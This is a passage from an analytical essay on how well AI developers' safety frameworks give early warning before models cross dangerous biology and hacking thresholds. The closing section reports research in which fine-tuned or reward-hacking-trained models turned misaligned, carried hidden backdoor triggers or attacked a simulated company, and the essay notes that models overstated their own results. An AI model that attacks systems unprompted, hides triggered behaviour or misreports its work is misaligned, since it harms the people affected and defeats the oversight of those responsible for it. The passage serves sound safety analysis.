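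Google DeepMind also moved from fixed numbers towards judgement. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, the company sets alert thresholds that flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often, or adjust those thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for the existing margin. That is the right response to a rise in g, but Google gives no figure for how much warning it wants to preserve.

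Google may also revise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This makes sense if the first threshold was too cautious, but a developer needs a good estimate of the remaining distance to know that, and Anthropic's admission suggests how rough such estimates can be.

Version 3.1 also introduces tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical levels and mark abilities that could cause significant harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Another applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google can use these levels to add safeguards earlier, but it does not state how far the tracked levels are below the critical ones.

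OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version has two main levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Automated tests indicate when a model may have reached a level, and closer study follows.

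Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same month, describes how new safeguards were guiding the speed of its development. Constantin reports that one of these safeguards, expanded monitoring, adds about 20% to the computation required. OpenAI still used the framework's existing levels on 1 September, when it rated Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the critical level for hacking.

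### Progress that the margin does not count

A margin measured in training computation can shrink without any further training, for example when users give a finished model better tools or more time to think. If such improvements are worth a factor u in effective compute after the test, the least warning becomes

W = (ln G − ln S − ln u) / g − T.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. In the worked example, a factor of five would make the warning come 5.7 months late instead of 2.7 months early. A factor of 20 would exceed Anthropic's sixfold margin, even if the company tested continuously.

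How wide the margin must be depends heavily on what the tests already include. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if extra work, using the best techniques known at the time, could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. Google now tries to test models with the tools and thinking time it expects users to give them. A developer who does this well has already counted known improvements, so u includes only later ones.

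Anthropic's requirement to test every three months, and Google's similar rule, were meant to catch these later improvements. These rules work if tools and fine-tuning improve slowly enough. But in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a larger token budget could immediately raise a model's measured ability by about as much as 13 months of progress at the earlier rate. An attacker with more money could get that improvement the day after a test.

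Effective compute may also be a poor measure of the improvements that make a model more dangerous. Anthropic originally suggested tracking it through measures such as a model's loss on test text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without a similar improvement in predicting text, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how close they are to being dangerous. Anthropic also noted in 2023 that it might be hard to predict what a large group of models could do together. A developer might then have to test the whole group, even if each model had passed its own tests.

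The formula still works with other units, as long as progress in those units is fairly regular. Suppose a precursor appears when a model's time horizon reaches 10 hours and the danger appears at 40 hours. That is two doublings, or 7.2 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. A developer who tests at every doubling would have at least 3.6 months of warning. The time horizon includes gains from reinforcement learning and tools, provided the testers use them.

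### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, which can speed up progress. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI said that its AI agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

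Neither figure measures the rate of progress. Work led by Claude might be less important than work led by people, and three days of an agent's work might contribute less than a day of a researcher's. METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before is more useful for the formula. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that this estimate applies to well-specified tasks. METR thinks AI is responsible for much of the speedup.

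If AI speeds up only one part of progress, that part must more than double in speed for overall progress to double. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a developer's computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. If computation still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of their usual progress in one.

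In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour faster progress would require. Better algorithms require both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress with the same computation requires nine times as much effective labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to around ten because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12.

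Cotra argues that making each researcher ten times faster would be worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams waste effort on coordination. Her calculation depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which nobody knows precisely. But it explains why reports of enormous productivity gains can be consistent with a much smaller gain in overall progress.

The table shows how faster algorithmic progress would affect Anthropic's original sixfold margin and fourfold interval, if computation continued to grow threefold a year.

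| Speed of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Least warning before testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 9-fold | 2.2 months |
| Three times the usual rate | 81-fold | 1.1 months |
| Ten times the usual rate | About 180,000-fold | 12 days |

The middle row corresponds to the doubling that METR estimated, and the last row is an illustration rather than a forecast. Measuring the new rate can take longer than the warning lasts. Chan and Huamani report that METR analysed data Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, or roughly two and a half months. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

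If progress keeps accelerating, a developer who assumes the current rate will overestimate the time left. If the rate of progress doubled every six months, a danger that seems a year away at today's rate would arrive in about seven and a half months, and one that seems 2.7 months away would arrive in 2.3. The error is small for near dangers, so acceleration mainly harms plans that depend on a long warning.

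### Thresholds that measure acceleration after it happens

All three companies treat the automation of AI research as a danger in its own right, partly because it could bring the other dangers sooner. Their definitions of it differ, and some allow much more warning than others.

| Policy | When the threshold for AI research is met |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model could greatly accelerate research at a leading company, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
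| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A company has used a model to accelerate AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than before |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or generational improvements take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it observes or expects a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to automation |

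The entries for Google and OpenAI each cover one of several levels in the company's framework. Google also has a higher level for fully automating a research team's work, and OpenAI has a lower one for models that help each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would.

OpenAI's second condition for the critical level could be criticized for providing a warning too late. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in 2024, three months at five times that speed would bring 18-fold growth, which is more than Anthropic's entire sixfold margin. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the models could already have passed other danger thresholds. The first condition, a superhuman research scientist, might provide an earlier warning, but a company could also reach fivefold acceleration with many agents that were good at different parts of the work,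 none of which matched that description.

Google's change from "could" to "has been used" has a similar disadvantage, since the company has to observe the acceleration first. Google argues that its own progress is good evidence because no outsider is likely to try harder to automate AI research. That is a fair argument about accuracy, but for timing it would be better to also test what the newest model can do before putting it to work.

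METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR also considered it weak evidence to survey staff on how they used the models, partly because the survey was small and people have trouble judging how much AI helps them.

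Anthropic's current wording allows an earlier warning because the company can act on an acceleration it only expects. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company did so in November, when it determined that it had met the threshold because of expected future models. But METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

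The timing of the warning also depends on which quantity has to double. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in overall capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Cotra calculates that productivity would have to rise roughly four- to ninefold before progress doubled. An alert threshold at doubled productivity would therefore be reached much earlier, though staff surveys might measure productivity badly. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

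### What could keep the pace down

There is good evidence that AI cannot yet do every part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human invention they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models came closer but already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

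If AI speeds up only some of the work, the rest becomes a bottleneck. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers people who spend half their time writing code. If every project needs fixed proportions of coding and other work, instant coding can at most double their output, because the other half still takes as long as before. More generally, if AI makes a share s of the work instant, it speeds up the project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

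Under this strict assumption, automating the 26% of research that Claude led would make Anthropic only 1.35 times as fast. METR's central estimate of two is higher, which could be because Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. Researchers may also change their methods to do more of the work that AI has made faster, for example by running many quick tests where they would once have thought carefully about one. Assuming fixed proportions therefore exaggerates the bottleneck. Under the same formula, the bottleneck can ease suddenly as automation increases. Automating 50% of the work makes research twice as fast, 90% makes it ten times as fast, and 95% twenty times.

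Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. There may be a bottleneck that researchers won't discover until they reach it. Experiments still require computation, and inventing new methods remains harder for AI than carrying out well-specified tasks. But Epoch AI's experiment tested only one kind of invention, and a company that can use AI to test human ideas much faster doesn't need AI to invent new methods.

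Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the growth of capabilities. This is persuasive for hospitals and government offices, which have to change rules and retrain staff. Slow organisational change provides less protection inside an AI company, where the people who build the models can use them at once. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow.

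Slow adoption could delay the first severe harm from misuse after a model becomes dangerous. Developers should be careful about counting this delay in the safety margin, because a small criminal group may adopt a new tool faster than the organisations it attacks.

### How wide is wide enough?

To choose a margin, a developer can start with the time it needs to respond. If testing, analysis and the preparation of safeguards take a total of R years, rearranging the formula gives

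G = S × e^(gR).

With tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the required margins are as follows.

| Time needed to respond | Margin at tenfold growth a year | Margin at hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7-fold | 13-fold |
| 6 months | 13-fold | 40-fold |
| 12 months | 40-fold | 400-fold |

Anthropic's sixfold margin would be too small in every case, although its plan to pause training made this less serious. Halving S from 4 to 2 would halve all of the required margins. Testing even more often would help less and less, because even a developer that tested continuously would need a hundredfold margin for a 12-month response at the higher rate.

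A wide margin also requires a precursor that appears very early. At a hundredth of a dangerous model's effective compute, the relevant abilities may be too weak for tests to detect, or so mild that many harmless models have them too. In the second case, the developer would get frequent false alarms and might start to ignore them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its assessment of misaligned models, the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. No margin in effective compute would help if the precursor appeared at the same time as the danger.

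Preparing safeguards in advance reduces R and is probably the easiest way to make a given margin sufficient. If a filter against biological misuse already works, a developer can switch it on as soon as a test gives a warning. But protecting against theft by a well-equipped state may involve changes to buildings, hardware and the way hundreds of people work, so the developer would have to begin long before the system reaches the alert threshold.

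The developer can also reduce g. If it stops increasing its models' abilities when the alarm sounds, it can prepare for as long as it needs, and the margin only has to be larger than the step. Slowing down also helps, since halving the growth rate doubles the time available. The commitment to pause mattered so much in the 2023 policy because, without one, a developer needs enough warning to finish preparing while development continues.

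In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company's roadmap treats the speed of research separately from the decision whether to release a dangerous model. A framework that covered several companies would reduce the pressure on each to use up its safety margin when its competitors use up theirs.

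## Did warning come before the thresholds that models have already crossed?

AI models have been reaching thresholds in their developers' safety policies since 2025, so the dates of the developers' warnings can be compared with the dates of the models that followed. The fullest records concern biology and hacking, and they show when a company either decided that a model had reached a certain level or could no longer rule this out. Nobody knows how close those levels are to the actual danger threshold.

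### Biology in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI set roughly the same threshold for biology. A model crosses it if it could substantially help someone with only basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards (the third of its AI Safety Levels) for such a model, and OpenAI classes it as High. The dates in this section come from the companies' system cards and announcements.

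| Date | Company | What it said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reports a substantial chance that its next model will need ASL-3 safeguards |
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI | Reports that its models are "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, because it cannot rule out that the model needs them |
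| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI | Warns that it expects upcoming models to reach the High level |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT agent, the first system it treats as High in biology |

Counting from February, Anthropic gave just under three months' notice and OpenAI gave 4.7 months. Both companies had their new safeguards working when the models came out. Anthropic's included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content and block it.

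Anthropic had named this danger in its 2023 policy, 20 months before it switched on the safeguards, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters. By February 2025 it was finishing work it had long known it would need. The three months that remained would have been very little time to build such filters from nothing.

The companies also partly controlled the outcome they were forecasting. Anthropic said in February that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, and in May it applied them as a precaution. OpenAI likewise said in July that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies had correctly predicted when they would stop being confident that their models were safe. Such predictions are useful because safeguards should be ready by then, but their accuracy doesn't confirm that a dangerous model was near.

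### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, nine months after it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still did not know whether its models had crossed the threshold. It wrote that its preset levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and it gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

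This is to be expected from tests of component abilities, because once almost every new model passes them, a pass is weak evidence of danger. To learn more, a developer has to run tests that are much closer to the dangerous task, and these take far longer.

The laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS cited was a test of this kind. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the nonprofit Active Site ran it. Novices had eight weeks to attempt several tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials they needed but minimal instructions. Active Site randomly assigned them to use the internet either with no language models or with several from the summer of 2025, some of which lacked their biological safeguards. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the three most important tasks, compared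 with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If models had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial this small would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because it would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 27%.

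The result also seems to conflict with AISI's finding that models greatly improved non-experts' chances of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment. Both can be true if a good plan is only a small part of what a beginner lacks. Laboratory work takes a lot of practical skill, and experts disagree about how much of it a novice can learn from text.

Even a much larger trial would have been partly out of date by the time it ended. Active Site tested models from the summer of 2025 and published its results in February 2026, when stronger models were already available. Anthropic describes the same problem with a long laboratory trial it supported. If each trial takes longer than developing the next model, a company could remain in the zone of ambiguity for several generations of models.

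Anthropic could act on its own doubts because the safeguards were feasible and not too burdensome, but it found that the same doubts made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. Similarly, the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when the threshold was too vague.

### Outside forecasts that missed in both directions

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table compares some of their median forecasts with what happened.

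| | Success with the internet only | Success with the internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew the most about virology did worst, although Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. Most respondents expected models to help a good deal, but in this trial the models did not measurably help.

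An earlier survey by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), had erred in the other direction. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most respondents did not expect models to match such a team before 2030, but tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

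Experts forecast models' success on a written test at least five years too late, and then overestimated how much models could help a beginner in a laboratory. A developer who scheduled its safeguards by the first forecast would have had them far too late, while relying on the second would have led it to overestimate the immediate danger.

Taken literally, the first survey implied that the estimated risk should have risen fivefold once o3 matched the virologists. But in the second survey, conducted after that, the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the respondents learned the result of the trial. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different samples and somewhat different questions, but it suggests that experts found the milestone less alarming once a model had reached it. The experts may have been right, given how little models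 helped in the trial.

One way to prevent this is to ask people in advance what a result would mean to them. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median estimate of the risk of an outbreak then rose to 0.7%. If a real trial produced that result, the same respondents would find it harder to say that it made no difference. They don't expect that result soon, as their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one.

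### Hacking before April 2026

Tests of hacking are quicker and less ambiguous, because a computer can check whether a break-in has worked. In one common kind, the capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. On one set of these exercises, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

OpenAI reported this rise on 10 December in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and said it was now planning as though each new model could reach the High level for hacking. A High model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws that nobody else knows about, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Axios noted in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI had issued a similar warning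 about bioweapons.

OpenAI was responding to a gain of 49 points in three months, not just being cautious in general, and would presumably not have changed its plans if scores had stayed at 27%. On 5 February 2026, eight weeks after this warning, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and, again as a precaution, treated a model as High for hacking for the first time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete doubled every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By February 2026, its internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Between November and April, task length would grow 1.5-fold at the slower rate and 2.1-fold at the faster one. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, but anyone who used it as one would have expected moderate improvement by April at either rate.

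Anthropic had more specific evidence about which hacking skill its models lacked. Claude Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, which Opus 4.6 almost never managed on its own. In March 2026 Anthropic described the model as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

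### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

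Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with earlier models in two experiments. In the first, the models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In the second, each model looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the severity of the worst crashes from 1 to 5, where 5 means an attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 caused many crashes at levels 1 and 2, but each reached level 3 only once and neither went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

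Such a jump could partly reflect the way small improvements on single steps compound over a long task. Suppose that both models made 300 attempts on Firefox and that each attempt took 20 steps, with a mistake on any step ruining the attempt. The results would then imply that reliability per step rose from about 78% to 97.5%. Compounding would explain why success went from almost nothing to 60%, but the improvement per step would still be large, since the newer model would have made only about a ninth as many mistakes.

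Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This fits Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which dangerous abilities rise along with general ones even if nobody wants them to. But it is only modest evidence, because programming and hacking are so closely related.

AISI's results make the jump look smaller. The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, has 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. That is a 38% increase, but Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete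 the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. A developer who had tracked only completed attacks would have had no warning, because no earlier model had completed one.

The best single run by any earlier model had already completed 22 steps, the same number that Mythos Preview averaged. That was probably the clearest sign, before April, that a complete attack was near. It would have been harder to recognise as a sign then than it is now, because the last ten steps could have turned out much harder than the rest.

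Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the jump by combining about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. A developer relying on the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview around November 2026. Epoch AI calculated this in June 2026, after Mythos Preview had appeared, so it shows how wrong such a forecast would have been, not that an actual forecast failed.

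AISI also found that both models clearly beat its trend. This was the largest jump it had recorded, but it lacked tasks hard enough to measure the jump's size. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a small token budget.

The jump was much less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But these organisations had also begun to search much harder, partly because Anthropic was offering selected partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that several AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Earlier models seem to have been good at finding flaws already.

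Finding flaws was therefore a real precursor to exploiting them. An attacker has to find an unknown flaw before using it, and models learned to find flaws before they could exploit them reliably. In March, anyone could have read Anthropic's statement that a leading model mainly lacked the ability to exploit flaws, but it sounded more reassuring than alarming. Only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. The statement would have been more useful with an estimate of how soon a model might gain the missing ability.

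Part of the improvement took place during the development of a single model. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Someone who had tested only the early version would have underestimated the later one.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview, AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier network for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, which followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

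In the Zero Energy cyber test, a model had to gain administrative control of a company's research systems without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models did so in every completed run and that an older one never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the numbers.

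| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The difference is too large to be luck, even with such small samples. Each newer model succeeded in all 11 or 12 of its attempts, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate in this test was above about 75%. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

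The conditions favoured the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists them, drawing on AISI's technical report. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

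The most awkward fault was a mistake in the network's configuration that let models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into an outside machine, a stage AISI had meant them to face. It is hard to say how much this helped them. The result is evidence that these models can break into a fairly secure network once they have a foothold, but it doesn't show that they could get into a well-defended company from outside while its staff were trying to stop them. These caveats matter less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same range and always failed.

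AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, slightly less than five months. If a test takes five months to build, the models it is used on will therefore be able to complete tasks about twice as long as its designers had in mind, even if progress only follows the trend.

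Still, other tests had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was making progress. CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack, including planning and recovering from failures. The table combines scores that Epoch AI collected with those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
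| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

So a model that never finished Zero Energy was already completing more than a quarter of these attacks. Irregular found a similar pattern on FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real, current products. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra raised these figures to 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite, so the benchmark can still measure further progress.

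A careful reader of these scores could have predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol's successors would sometimes break into hardened networks, but it was much harder to predict that the next model would do so every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* correctly identified hardened targets as a clear weakness of that model, but its successor no longer had this weakness.

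The Last Ones gave more warning than Zero Energy partly because testers can count how many of its 32 known steps a model completes. In a network with no planted way in, nobody knows the steps beforehand, so partial progress is harder to score. So the features that make a test realistic can also make it worse at giving early warning. Testers could use both kinds of test, or work out the stages from a successful run and then check how many of them older models had reached.

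OpenAI already knew the danger was serious before AISI's result. It had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking at the start of September, and AISI's tests support that rating. OpenAI had also strengthened the model's safeguards before release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement but would not be enough on its own. If someone tried ten different tricks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to risky ones.

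### Was the warning good enough to act on?

In both fields, developers knew that their models were approaching a threshold. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges and on component tests in biology rose before anyone declared that a model had crossed one, as did the number of steps completed in AISI's simulations. This supports the early-warning property, at least in fields where people had already decided what to look for.

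They knew much less about timing. In biology, Anthropic forecast that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, which was about as precise as a developer could hope to be. In hacking, OpenAI could say only that any new model might reach the High level, and AISI's trend suggested at most moderate improvement by April. The two companies gave between eight weeks and 4.7 months of notice, which is enough time to finish a filter but not to rebuild a company's security against theft by a state.

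How clear a warning had to be depended on what the developer needed to do in response. Anthropic and OpenAI were unsure whether their models were dangerous, and that was enough to justify switching on biological safeguards. Persuading competitors to slow down would have required something closer to proof, which even a laboratory trial could not provide.

Anthropic learned how large the jump to Mythos Preview was by testing the finished model. The company could still withhold the model from the public and give software companies time to fix flaws, so late detection was enough to limit misuse. A full early warning would have had to come from Opus 4.6, before Anthropic trained its successor, but the evidence from Opus 4.6 indicated the direction of progress far better than its speed.

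### Crossings that nobody noticed

These cases probably make early warning look better than it is, because people record only the crossings they notice, and they are more likely to notice one they were expecting. Suppose warnings come before half of all crossings, and developers notice 90% of the crossings they were warned about but only 30% of the others. Of every 100 crossings, they would record 45 that followed a warning and 15 that did not. Warnings would appear to come before 75% of crossings, when the true figure is 50%.

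A few results hint that some models crossed thresholds without warning. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory first tested 18 models for persuasion and manipulation, most were already past its yellow line, so the line gave no advance notice for those models. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had met the company's threshold for automated AI research four months before Anthropic said so. Both cases came to light because someone eventually checked. Where nobody has built a test, or where a company keeps a model and its results private, a failed warning would go unnoticed until the model caused visible harm.

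False alarms are also hard to count. If models from 2025 could not have helped anyone build a biological weapon, the warnings that February were false alarms about danger, though they were correct predictions of what the companies would do. The absence of an attack can't show whether the models were dangerous, because we would expect no attack if the models were harmless or if the safeguards worked. To score these warnings, researchers would need trials that measure what the models could have done without safeguards. The trials would need enough participants to detect a moderate effect, and they would have to finish before the next model arrives.

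## Does early warning cover what a system will do as well as what it can do?

The warnings before those crossings were about ability. Developers now run models that can break into fairly secure networks, so it increasingly matters whether a model would do so without being asked, which depends on its propensities. If a developer could tell from its present model how the next one will tend to behave, it could prepare for bad behaviour as well as dangerous skill.

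Behaviour is harder to test than ability. A tester who sees a model succeed once knows that it can do the task, but can't prove from any number of harmless runs that it will never do harm. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 test runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time under those conditions. It could still misbehave almost 3,000 times in a million similar uses, and real use may differ from the tests. AISI considers it a significantly harder scientific problem to find out whether models will misbehave given the chance than to measure what they can do.

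Behaviour is even harder to forecast than ability. More training computation tends to raise most abilities together, but researchers have no comparable rule for how a model tends to behave.

### Small changes in training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave a user computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave seriously bad answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should rule over humans. The original model did not do this. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a class on computer security. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular signal appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the signal would have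 found nothing wrong.

Anthropic saw unwanted behaviour spread in a similar way from training that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained this way, along with eight ordinary Claude models, in a simplified simulation of the break-in at Hugging Face. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. Anthropic deliberately made the attack easy, so the difference reflects willingness more than skill, and a test of hacking ability could have missed it.

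A less extreme change in training involved a commercial model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions. The first was trained partly on tasks meant to teach it limits, such as an impossible task on which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's behaviour tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because staff found it much more usable.

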